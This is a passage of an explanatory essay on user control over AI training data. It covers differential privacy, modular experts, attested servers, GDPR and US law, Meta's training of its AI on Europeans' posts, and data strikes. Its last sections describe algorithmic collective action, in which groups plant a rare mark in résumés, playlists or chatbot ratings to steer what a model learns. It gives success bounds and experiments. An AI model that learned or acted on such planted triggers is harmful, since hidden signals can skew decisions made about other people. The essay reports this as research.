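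### One record or one person

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a passage of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, rather than to a person. If Google sampled the same document twice for the training data, the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

A guarantee that protects each record is weaker for a person who supplies many of them. As a general rule, ε is multiplied by the number of records. With ten passages, an ε of 2 becomes 20, and e^20 is about 485 million, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. An average Echo household supplies thousands of recordings a year. More careful calculations can give a stronger guarantee, but the household is still less protected than each recording.

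*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) describes how to protect all of a user's data together. The developer first caps the number of examples from each user. It can then add more noise, or choose whole users at random for each batch and limit each user's combined effect. A lower cap requires less noise but discards more of what heavy users wrote.

The Google researchers tested both methods on a model with 350 million weights, which they trained further on Stack Overflow posts and news articles. Both versions did better than the model without the extra training, and choosing whole users usually worked best. This suggests that a company could protect each customer's chats as a whole when it adapts an existing model to them. But the model was small, and the experiment did not protect the data used in its original training.

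Even this protection can fail when several people reveal the same secret. Sinha and McKenna (2025), who announced the VaultGemma model, explain that it learns essentially nothing from a fact in a single passage but can generally supply one that appears in many. Protection for each user should keep Alex's chemotherapy out of the model if one friend mentions it to a chatbot, but it might not if dozens of friends do so from their own accounts.

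### Privacy without influence

Differential privacy protects people by limiting how much any one person's data can change the model. This suits someone whose main fear is exposure, and it makes withdrawal after training less urgent. But it doesn't help Sabrina, the reluctant website moderator, who objects to contributing at all.

Private training also makes it harder for people to change a model on purpose. Solanki and colleagues give the example of job applicants who all add the same keyword to their CVs, hoping that an automated profiling system will learn to associate it with a valuable skill. Private training reduces the effect of each CV and adds noise, so the group may need more members to succeed. The researchers derived this result mathematically, then confirmed it by simulating such campaigns on several datasets.

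That resistance helps protect a model from people who want to corrupt it, but it also weakens legitimate pressure from the people a system is used to judge. The company sets ε, so it decides how much protection people get and how much influence they lose. Customers can't confirm ε by examining the finished weights, so the mathematics alone doesn't meet the verification condition either.

### A part that can come out

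FlexOlmo takes the opposite approach and keeps each contributor's influence separate. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released it in July 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several sub-networks (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

Ai2 first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner would then take a copy, add a new expert and train only that expert on its own data, with everything else frozen. Because every expert is trained alongside the same public model, the experts can also work together. The owner sends back the expert's weights and a short list of numbers that the router uses to identify text that suits the expert. Removing the owner's contribution later means deleting the expert and its list, with no retraining. This avoids the difficulty of unlearning,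 because the data never affected the other experts.

Ai2 tested the design with seven datasets standing in for private ones, including news, computer code, mathematics and Reddit posts. Adding all seven experts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4, and the mathematics score from 8.2 to 48.5. A smaller FlexOlmo with four experts scored 47.8. A comparable model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but took twice as much computing power to train. Trained on half the data with the same computing power as FlexOlmo, it scored 46.3. Keeping the data separate therefore had little downside in training, but running several experts at once takes more computing power for each reply.

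To test withdrawal, Shi and colleagues removed the news expert. The model became worse at writing news, but its other scores barely changed.

The researchers also tested whether an expert's weights could leak its owner's data. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations per document. The model closely reproduced 0.7 percent of the documents, compared with 1.6 percent for a model trained on the mathematics alone and 0.1 percent for one not trained on the data. The researchers advise owners of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy.

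Ai2 says in *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) that owners can decide who uses their expert and when, switch it off at any time and receive credit when the model uses it. A hospital could therefore allow its expert to be used for medical research but not advertising, and withdraw it later. But this only works if whoever runs the model respects those decisions. If an owner publishes an expert's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them.

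### From hospitals to individuals

The "data owner" in this design is an organisation, and its interests may differ from those of the people whose words it holds. A hospital could withdraw its expert, but a patient could not. If Sabrina's website supplied an expert, the site's owners would decide whether to remove it, and she would be no better off.

Giving each person an expert would be impractical. Each owner in Ai2's test trained an expert on 50 billion tokens. A chatbot user with 100 chats of 1,000 tokens each has only 100,000 tokens, so it would take 500,000 such users to supply enough data for one expert. An expert trained on one person's chats would also be of little use to anyone else.

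Size is another obstacle. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), each FlexOlmo expert is as large as a full model, so the approach works for only a handful of contributors. In *FlexMoRE* (2026), Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, a Danish team that wants hospitals, universities and public bodies to contribute experts, reduced this problem by replacing six full-size experts with much smaller approximations. This cut the combined model from 33.27 billion weights to 10.75 billion, and its average score rose slightly, from 45.46 to 47.18.

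The smaller experts still average about 0.6 billion weights. Giving each of ChatGPT's 700 million users one would take about 400 quadrillion weights, and the router would have to choose among 700 million experts for every token. Adapters can be much smaller, but shrinking them doesn't solve the shortage of data. A personal part makes more sense on someone's own phone, where it could learn their accent and serve only them.

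For shared models, people would have to contribute in groups. Half a million customers could supply the data for one expert, a part of the model that can be retrained separately. If some of them left, the company would retrain only that expert, on about 50 billion tokens instead of more than a trillion. Withdrawal still wouldn't be instant, because retraining takes time. Someone would also have to decide for the group who may use its expert.

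### Checking what runs in the data centre

All these designs depend on the company running the software it describes. Secure hardware can let outsiders partly check whether it does. When a server starts, a chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the server's software. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware. Before sending anything, the customer's phone checks the signature and the fingerprint. It then encrypts the request so that only the approved system can read it.

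Apple introduced servers of this kind, called Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, which host its most capable model. Apple says that the servers don't retain requests and that no administrator, including its own, can look inside them while they run.

Apple's phones accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish every version so that researchers can inspect it. It also records the Google hardware in the system in a log that nobody can secretly alter, and it gives researchers access to live servers. For the components most likely to leak data if compromised, Apple requires proof from at least two independent suppliers.

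This is a stronger basis for trust than a privacy policy, but most customers would rely on experts to do the checking. The published software is in machine instructions that few people can read, and researchers can miss a flaw. The signatures are also only as trustworthy as the chips that produce them. Apple said in its announcement that the Google servers would gain the full set of protections gradually over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple planned to publish an updated security guide later in the year, and that the companies had not disclosed which Google data centres were involved.

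Apple uses the system to answer requests, but a company could apply the same idea to training. It could publish a program that excludes the chats of everyone who has opted out, or that adds the noise required for differential privacy, and the hardware could certify that this program produced the final weights. An auditor would still need to check the input data, because even a correct program would train on a customer's chats if the company had left her off the opt-out list.

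## What can people enforce by law?

If a company trains on a customer's chats after she has opted out, she needs a right she can enforce herself, or a regulator or court that will act for her. Better software can't force the company to correct what it did. In the European Union, the GDPR gives people the same rights against nearly any company that holds their data. Americans' rights depend on their state, their age and the kind of data the company holds.

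### When a company doesn't need consent

News stories about AI training often imply that companies in Europe always need people's consent to use their data. They don't. The GDPR has six legal grounds, and a company needs only one of them for each purpose:

- The person consents.
- The company needs the data to carry out a contract with the person.
- A law obliges the company to use it.
- Someone's life depends on it.
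- The work is an official task in the public interest.
- The company or someone else has a legitimate interest in using the data, and the person's own interests don't outweigh it.

noyb, an Austrian group that brings privacy complaints and lawsuits across Europe, explains legitimate interest with a bank's security cameras. A thief won't consent to the filming, but the bank may have a good enough reason to film him anyway.

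In Europe, a customer's contract for a voice assistant covers answering their requests, but not training on them. The EDPB's voice assistant guidelines describe a user who has to repeat a command three times, after which reviewers correct the transcripts and the company adds them to its training data. The assistant already worked when the customer started using it, so improving it isn't necessary to fulfil the contract. The company also needs consent to store or access data on the device for training.

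Companies that train on chats or public posts more often rely on legitimate interest. In 2024 Ireland's regulator asked how that should work for AI, because national authorities had no common position. The answer came that December in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which sets out a three-step test:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
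2. The company must need the data, with no less intrusive way to reach the same goal, and the amount must be proportionate.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest. This depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect the use, given where they shared the data, whether it was public and what they had been able to learn about the training.

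Almost any AI company can pass the first step. The second is harder. Apple says it trained its latest models without its customers' private data or interactions, so a competitor would have to explain why it can't do the same. At the third step, the survey is relevant because fewer than half of speaker owners knew how long companies kept their recordings, which is evidence that many would not expect the recordings to be in a training set.

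A company that fails the third step can add safeguards to tip the balance in its favor. The EDPB's suggestions include replacing real names with fake ones, waiting between collecting data and training on it, and letting anyone opt out beforehand without conditions. But the company applies the test itself, and outsiders might not examine the result until someone complains.

### What a person can demand

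Four rights matter most to someone whose words a company may use for training:

| Right | Who must act | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The person, by asking for a copy | Records, and an account of how the company uses them |
| Erasure | The person, by asking; a regulator can also order it | Records, and possibly a model that has kept personal data |
| Objection | The person, if the company relies on legitimate interest | A purpose, such as future training |
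| Withdrawing consent | The person, if the company relies on consent | Further training on the data, but not a model already trained |

The company normally has a month to respond. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the person can complain to a national data protection authority or go to court.

Iqbal and colleagues used access requests to find the advertising interests that Amazon had attached to their test accounts. For voice assistants, the EDPB says companies should supply the audio and transcripts, and that a link to the customer's request history generally isn't enough because it shows only part of the data.

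Enforcing the right can take much longer than a month. In December 2025, Austria's Supreme Court ruled that Meta must give users all their personal data, along with its source, its recipients and the purpose of each use. Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb, brought the case in 2014. According to noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!* (2026), the case went to the Austrian Supreme Court three times and to the EU's highest court twice. Few people could spend 11 years in court to find out what a chatbot company holds about them.

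The EDPB interprets the right of erasure broadly. Under its guidelines, people should be able to delete recordings and transcripts by voice, as easily as they supplied them. The EDPB also rejects keeping recordings until the customer asks for their deletion, which Amazon's 2023 settlement in the United States still permits for active adult customers.

People without accounts have these rights too. The dinner guest who mentioned Alex's chemotherapy could ask Amazon to send her the clip or delete it, without going through the host. But she would have to know the clip existed, and Amazon would have to find her voice in the host's history without giving her the host's other recordings. The EDPB's instruction to delete mistaken recordings protects her better because it doesn't depend on her asking.

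The right to object puts more of the burden on the company. If someone objects to a use based on legitimate interest, the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Strictly, the GDPR gives this right to people with reasons "relating to" their own situation, so the EDPB recommends that AI companies offer an opt-out that requires no reasons.

If a company relied on consent to process someone's data, that person can withdraw it. Under the EDPB's voice assistant guidelines, the company doesn't have to delete a model it has already trained on the person's recordings. But it should choose models that don't limit its ability to stop processing someone's data. These two positions are hard to reconcile because removing one person's influence from a model is difficult.

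### Does a model contain personal data?

Personal data means information relating to someone who can be identified. If a trained model contains no personal data, the rights of access and erasure apply only to the stored records.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI, took that position in July 2024 in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. The paper uses the invented name Mia Müller as an example. A language model would split the name into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training would adjust the numbers that relate them. "Mü" is more often followed by "ller" than by "he", which would make *Mühe*, the German word for effort. The HmbBfDI argued that this is a fact about German and not about any particular Mia Müller. A library card number is different, because the library can use it to look up one person.

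Researchers had extracted training data from language models before Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, gave its view. The HmbBfDI argued that some matches between a model's output and its training data are coincidences, and that extraction takes expertise, money and access to the original training data to check the results. Under European case law, information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI concluded that people could demand access to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, or have them corrected or deleted, but had no such rights over the model itself. It also concluded that an organisation could lawfully use a model that another company had trained unlawfully.

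Five months later, the EDPB declined to treat every model as anonymous. In its opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely, taking into account every means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

- Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set from the model.
- Someone obtains such data through ordinary questions, whether or not they intended to.

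Regulators have to decide this for each model, using the developer's records of how it filtered the data and tested the model against attacks.

The EDPB's approach fits the evidence better. The HmbBfDI's point about tokens would apply equally to an audio file, which is also a list of numbers that don't individually describe a person. The answer should depend on whether someone can extract the information, and people without access to GPT-2's weights have done so. Someone who wants her phone number kept private is exposed if that number alone can be recovered, even though the HmbBfDI is right that no "key" can restore a model's whole training set.

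The HmbBfDI was right that most people's words can't be recovered from a model, and for those people the two positions lead to much the same result. The dispute matters most for the minority whose data a model has memorised, and they would find it hard to prove that it has.

Hamburg's commissioner seems to have abandoned his 2024 position during a court hearing in May 2025. Pesch (2025), a law professor, reports this in *AI hot mess*, relying on two people who were there, one of them on the side suing Meta. In July 2025, Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

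### If the training was unlawful

A regulator that finds unlawful training can fine the company, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If the company can't erase only that data, the EDPB's opinion allows regulators to order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, so a regulator may consider whether the company could retrain the model instead.

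What happens to the model afterwards depends on who is using it and whether it has kept personal data:

- **The same company runs a model that has kept personal data.** Regulators have to judge each case. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, its earlier violation counts against it.
- **Another company runs a model that has kept personal data.** That company should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a violation.
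- **The developer has made the model anonymous.** If running it no longer involves personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply, and the unlawful training doesn't make its use unlawful.

The law's treatment of anonymous models leaves a serious gap for anyone who objects to having contributed at all. Suppose a company trained unlawfully on the discussions that Sabrina, the website moderator, helped to run, and could show that nobody can extract anything about her from the model. A regulator could still fine the company for the training, but the company could keep selling the model.

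Courts can overturn a regulator's fine. In December 2024, Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

### Meta's training on Europeans' posts

Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts became the main European test of legitimate interest. In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, about the plan. Users learned of it in June from an email about a new privacy policy. noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, the DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan. The DPC then asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models.

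In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with training its AI on adults' public posts and comments and their conversations with its AI. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on May 21, lists the changes Meta made in response to regulators, including clearer notices, a longer notice period, an easier objection form, removal of identifying details and filters on the model's output. Meta also had to report by October on how well these safeguards worked. The changes improved the opt-out, but Meta still didn't have to ask people to opt in.

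The HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that users who fill in Meta's objection form don't have to give reasons. One objection covers all accounts a user has linked in Meta's Accounts Centre, but each unlinked account needs its own.

The objection has three important limits:

- It affects only future training. Someone who objected in July 2025 could not remove posts that Meta had used since training began on May 27.
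- It doesn't cover other people's accounts. If a woman objects but her brother doesn't, Meta may train on the photographs of her that he posts publicly. She can ask him to object too, or to delete them.
- People without a Meta account have a separate form, which asks for more detail and supporting documents.

Private messages can also end up in training data. Meta says it doesn't train on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. Pesch points out that Meta's policy covers messages that other people send to the AI, including a voice message that the recipient has the AI transcribe. The person who recorded the message may never find out.

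### The Cologne ruling

A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training before it began. It argued that Meta had no valid legal ground for the training and that combining data from Facebook and Instagram broke the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms merge personal data from their services.

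The court refused on May 23, 2025. Meta's legitimate interest was in developing and marketing a new AI product, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The court accepted this commercial interest as sufficient, so Meta didn't need consent. European law gives extra protection to sensitive information, such as information about health or religion, but the judges found that users who post such details about themselves publicly must know that anyone can read them.

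Using sensitive information about other people was harder to justify, because a woman whose friend posts about her illness hasn't made it public herself. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges thought, though they weren't entirely sure, that the ban on using such information would apply only once she asked for its removal from the post or the training data. She would therefore have to find out about the post, and Meta's use of it, before the law protected her.

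Pesch criticises the court for relying on informal statements from a Meta manager in California, although German courts normally expect formal ones that carry criminal penalties if false. She also criticises it for giving great weight to the DPC's statement, a single page published the night before the hearing that didn't cite any provision of the GDPR. According to the two people she spoke to, the decision reversed the views the judges had expressed in the hearing.

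This is partly because judges in urgent cases have to rely on a quick review of the evidence. The posts were also already public and users could object, which gave the court reasons to side with Meta for the time being. But the interim ruling mattered more than usual because Meta started training on May 27 and, according to the HmbBfDI, nobody can remove the influence of the data from the model afterwards. The HmbBfDI had considered issuing its own urgent order but dropped the idea after the judgment for the sake of a consistent European approach.

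A Dutch foundation, SOMI, tried again in the northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein on June 27, after the judges in May had lacked time for a full examination. In August the court there dismissed the request because the training had been under way too long for the matter to still be urgent.

noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) stressed that the Cologne ruling was only interim and that the main proceedings would settle the question. At that point, Computer Weekly reported, the consumer groups had not yet brought their main cases.

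noyb had already threatened one of its own. In a letter to Meta that May, it demanded that the company stop, and argued that it could ask for consent instead. If only 10 percent of Meta's roughly 400 million European users agreed, it would have data from 40 million people, which noyb considered plenty for learning European languages. It also calculated what a class action might cost Meta if each user received €500:

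400 million × €500 = €200 billion

No court has awarded anything like this. noyb's annual report, published in October 2026, mentions the letter but no lawsuit over the training. The group's first collective case is against an Austrian credit agency. It sees collective cases as its main new way of enforcing the law, but it has limited staff and money. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) could still act against AI companies itself, and in 2025 it opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' data from X to train generative AI, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

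### The EU may write the answer into law

European governments want to settle the argument in the developers' favour. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) describes the package as simplification.

A proposed GDPR article would state that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), many developers already rely on this ground, but lawyers dispute whether they may. The new article refers to the existing ground, so companies would presumably still have to weigh their interests against people's rights. But consumer groups would find it much harder to argue that AI training always requires consent.

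The governments kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Given the dispute over what a model contains, a narrower definition could have put more models beyond the reach of the law. Critics still objected to the governments' position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, summed it up as more AI training and less data protection, and noyb's *AI* (2026) called it "digital expropriation".

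None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and must then negotiate with the governments and the European Commission, which proposed the changes. Until they agree, companies that rely on legitimate interest risk a court finding that their training failed the test.

### California's rights

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. California's Consumer Privacy Act comes closest among the older state laws. It lets residents find out what data a company holds about them, have that data corrected or deleted, and stop the company from selling it or sharing it for certain kinds of advertising.

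The right to stop sales doesn't help much with training, because a company that trains its own model on its own customers' chats isn't selling those chats. The right of deletion covers only information that the company collected from the person making the request, so Alex could not use it to remove what a friend had told a chatbot about the chemotherapy. Residents can sue only over certain data breaches. For other violations, they have to rely on the state's attorney general or its privacy agency.

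California went further than Hamburg in recognising that a model can contain personal information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member who wrote one of the bills on the subject, was dismayed by the HmbBfDI's paper. "It's fascinating that anyone would contend that private data is not being stored", she told Bloomberg Tax in *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*. Since January 2025, the state's definition of personal information has included information held in AI systems that can output it. A Californian can therefore argue that her right of deletion covers a model that has memorised her phone number, though the law doesn't specify how the company should remove it.

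### Orders to destroy a model

The FTC has avoided the problem of unlearning by ordering companies to destroy whole models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users it would apply face recognition to their pictures only if they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, it was on by default and users couldn't turn it off, except in the EU, Illinois, Texas and Washington, where laws on such data are stricter. Everalbum also kept photos from closed accounts and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the photos from closed accounts, the face data it had taken without consent and the models it had built with users' pictures.

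A year later, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that the app had collected data from children under 13 without properly notifying their parents or getting their consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms developed from it.

These orders took away what the companies had gained from the data, which deleting recordings can't do, so they met the condition of effective withdrawal more fully than any customer's request could have. But customers can't ask a court for this remedy under the law the FTC enforces, so they depend on the agency to bring a case. The FTC also used the remedy against small products with narrow purposes. Its 2023 settlement with Amazon over children's Alexa recordings let Amazon keep its existing models. Destroying a speech recogniser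 that millions of people use, because some of its training was unlawful, would harm many customers who had done nothing wrong. A regulator could instead order a company to retrain without the data by a fixed date, as the EDPB's opinion allows.

The FTC may now test its powers against the largest chatbot companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about their privacy policies as well as safety incidents. The subpoenas don't mean that either company broke the law.

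### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois lets individuals enforce their rights more directly. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act covers voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. A company that collects voiceprints must tell people in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and get their written agreement. People can sue a company that violates their rights for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. Since 2024, a person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same company.

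A federal court has certified a class of about 1.2 million Alexa users in Illinois under this law. At the lower amount, their claims would be worth:

1.2 million × $1,000 = $1.2 billion

A company can't treat that as a minor expense, so the risk of owing it is a strong reason to ask first. Because the amount is fixed, nobody has to count each person's recordings, which was the difficulty that kept bystanders in Garner v. Amazon from suing for damages as a class.

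The law covers identifying speakers, however, not speech recognition in general, so a company that trains on recordings of someone's requests without taking a voiceprint may not violate it. In Europe, the EDPB likewise requires explicit consent before a voice assistant identifies people by voice. It warns that a smart speaker set up to recognise its owner may have to compare everyone else's voice with the owner's, including those of guests who don't know about it. It recommends that the device create and store voiceprints locally and check a voice only when a user asks.

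### What the settlements paid

Owners of Apple and Google devices sued over voice assistants that started by accident and over the use of the resulting recordings. Both companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Apple agreed to pay $95 million, and each American owner could claim up to $20 per device for at most five devices. Claimants had to swear that Siri had started by accident during a conversation they meant to be private. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant.

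Apple also had to confirm that it had deleted the individual Siri recordings it collected before October 2019, and to explain more clearly how customers could choose to share recordings. Customers received a little money from the lawsuit, but they didn't get any say over models that those recordings may have helped to train.

### Amazon brings back arbitration

Even these modest settlements depended on people being able to sue together. Many companies' terms instead require arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides each customer's dispute separately, with very limited grounds for appeal. Hardly anyone would go through that alone for $20.

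Amazon used to require customers to settle disputes in arbitration. Lawyers filed more than 75,000 individual claims for customers, many of them over Alexa recordings, which left Amazon facing tens of millions of dollars in filing fees. In 2021 it dropped the requirement and let customers go to court.

In August 2026, Amazon made arbitration compulsory again. Customers who accept the new terms will find it harder to bring another case like Garner. Regulators can still act, because a customer's contract doesn't bind them. In Garner, Judge Lasnik did not hold Lorlie Tesoriero to the terms her husband had accepted. If other judges apply the same reasoning to arbitration, people who never accepted Amazon's terms, such as a dinner guest recorded at a customer's home, could still take Amazon to court even when the customer could not.

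## Can users gain control by acting together?

Amazon's arbitration clause makes it harder for customers to sue together, but they can still act together by withholding their data, altering it according to a shared plan, building their own system or taking part in a company's public consultation. One household's recordings make almost no difference to a speech recogniser, so people who want influence need to act with others.

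### Data strikes

In a data strike, people withhold or delete data to make a company's systems worse until it meets their demands. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommendation system, using a public dataset of a million ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films. In each simulation, a random group deleted its ratings, and the researchers trained the system on the rest. Strikers kept using the service but, like new visitors, saw films ranked by average rating. Boycotters stopped using the service.

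The researchers scored the system by its "hits". If a person gave at least four stars to ten films whose ratings the researchers had kept out of training, the system picks the ten films it predicts that person will like best. Each pick that the person rated four stars or more is a hit. People who have left get no hits.

| What users do | Share of possible hits |
|---|---|
| Everyone takes part | 77.4% |
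| 30% strike | 76.7% |
| 30% boycott | 53.9% |

The strike had a small effect, but it removed half the benefit of personalisation, since showing everyone the same list would have lowered the system's score by only 1.4 points. Vincent and colleagues cite a figure of $1 billion for the value of personalisation to Netflix. The boycott did far more damage, mainly because the service lost the customers as well as their ratings.

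Strikes were less effective with a larger dataset. With 20 million ratings, a strike by 30 percent of users removed 37 percent of the benefit of personalisation, but the strikers bore most of the loss. People who hadn't joined lost only 4.2 percent, compared with 25.4 percent in the smaller dataset. Causing non-strikers the same loss in the larger dataset would have required 77 percent of users to strike.

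A simple calculation shows why large systems are hard to damage. Suppose a model's error falls as the 0.1 power of its data, which is close to what researchers have measured for some language models:

error = c ÷ k^0.1

Here k is the amount of data and c is a constant. If a share s of the data disappears, the error grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s)^0.1.

| Share of data withheld | Increase in error |
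|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 25.9% |

Strikers would have to withhold 99.9 percent of the data to double the error. The calculation assumes that everyone's data is equally useful and that the company cannot replace the withheld data.

Recruiting even 30 percent would be very difficult. At Netflix it would have meant about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. Vincent and colleagues considered 30 percent realistic because surveys found that 28 to 35 percent of consumers had bought or avoided products for political reasons. But those people had acted against many different companies at different times.

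Smaller groups can do more damage to the part of a system that serves people like them. When half the fans of horror films went on strike, hits fell by 0.24 percent for the other horror fans and by only 0.03 percent for everyone else. Speakers of an uncommon dialect would have similar leverage over a speech recogniser, but they and their neighbours would experience most of the extra mistakes.

### Companies can find other data

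A strike is also a weaker threat if the company can get its data elsewhere. Hutiri and colleagues point out that developers may no longer need the original data if they train later models on synthetic data, which is the output of earlier models. Deleting old data does little if the company keeps the weights trained on it, a practice that Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) call "data laundering" in *Data Leverage*.

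A company can also license people's words from someone else who holds them. Ajmani and colleagues recount how moderators made more than 8,000 Reddit communities private in protest at the site's new data relationships with AI companies. The moderators could close a forum for a while, but Reddit still held the archive and has since licensed its discussions to Google and OpenAI.

Synthetic data can't contain a street name or slang word that appeared after the model generating it was trained, and licensing other data costs money. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* argues that people who produce information should bargain as a group over its use in AI. The 2025 paper contends that this would also help AI development by maintaining a steady supply of varied human work. Journalists or musicians could plausibly do this because they already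 have unions and publishers, but people who ask a smart speaker for the weather have no organisation to bargain for them.

Vincent and colleagues' 2020 framework includes a gentler tactic, "conscious data contribution", in which people give their data to a competitor they prefer. The curve that protects a large company from a strike helps the competitor here. In the calculation above, a rival with a fifth of the data would make only about 17 percent more errors than the leader. The researchers cite an estimate that 20 percent of a system's users could bring a competitor to about 80 percent of the best possible performance. But the competitor would still need computing power and customers, and people who share their chats may also reveal their friends' secrets.

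### Teaching a model a shared signal

People can also keep supplying data but agree to alter it so that the model learns something useful to them. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large such a group has to be. In their main example, freelancers all add the same unusual mark to their résumés. If the hiring platform lets them, they also list the skill they want its software to associate with the mark.

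The group succeeds if the model gives the chosen answer when someone adds the mark to a new résumé. Hardt and colleagues proved a minimum success rate for this strategy, and their revised paper corrected how it depends on flaws in the model. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate it as:

success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

Here α is the group's share of the data, and ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the mark. Δ measures how strongly those ordinary résumés point to a different answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). ε measures how far the model falls short of an ideal model.

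With an ideal model, ε is 0 and the last part shrinks to Δ. Such a model gives the commonest answer for each kind of résumé. For any particular marked résumé, the group wins if:

α × (how common it is in the group's data) > (1 − α) × (how common it is in ordinary data) × Δ

Adding up the cases in which the group might lose gives the formula. The group therefore only has to outnumber the people who were already using the mark, not everyone else. The next table assumes an ideal model and the worst case for the group, in which Δ is 1.

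| Group's share of the data | Guaranteed success, mark in 1 of 10,000 ordinary résumés | Guaranteed success, mark in 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | None |
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 91% |

A rare mark thus lets one person in a thousand steer the model. These are minimums, so a group may do better.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag résumés with up to ten computing skills. A simulated group inserted an unusual dash every 20 words in its résumés and changed their skill labels. The group consistently controlled the model with fewer than 125 résumés, less than 0.5 percent of the training data.

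Changing only the text was harder. The group needed to mark about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1 and 5 percent of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, it could get the skill onto the model's list of predictions but couldn't reliably make it the top one.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested the idea on music recommendations. They simulated fans who each added the same song by a little-known artist to a playlist, and trained a public version of the streaming service Deezer's recommender on playlists from Spotify. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 percent of the playlists got the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. They did this by carefully choosing where to put the song in each playlist, for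 example just before a popular song. Putting it at the same position in every playlist had very little effect.

Members of real groups make mistakes, and Karan and colleagues measured the effect in the résumé task. When some simulated members used the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong places, success fell in the worst cases from nearly 100 percent to just under 60 percent. A group with 0.25 percent of the data and few mistakes did better than one twice its size in which 40 percent of members got the instructions wrong. Groups can also interfere with each other. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, found that when groups want different answers for the same signal, the larger one tends to get its answer.

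### What a shared signal can't do

These experiments all assume that the company trains on the altered data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) notes that users often can't control whether it does. People also can't revise altered data once a company has copied it, so developers can study the changes and train a model to resist them. If a company finds and deletes the altered records, the group has only held a small data strike. Solanki and colleagues showed that differential privacy also weakens a group's signal.

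Voice assistants are a poor target because reviewers, not customers, decide the correct transcript of each clip. Chatbots are a better target because users rate the replies themselves. Blind users, for instance, could agree to begin their messages with the same unusual phrase and give a thumbs-up only to replies that work well with a screen reader. A chatbot trained on those ratings might learn to give such replies to messages that begin with the phrase. None of these experiments tested this on a commercial chatbot, and participants would have to let the company train on their conversations.

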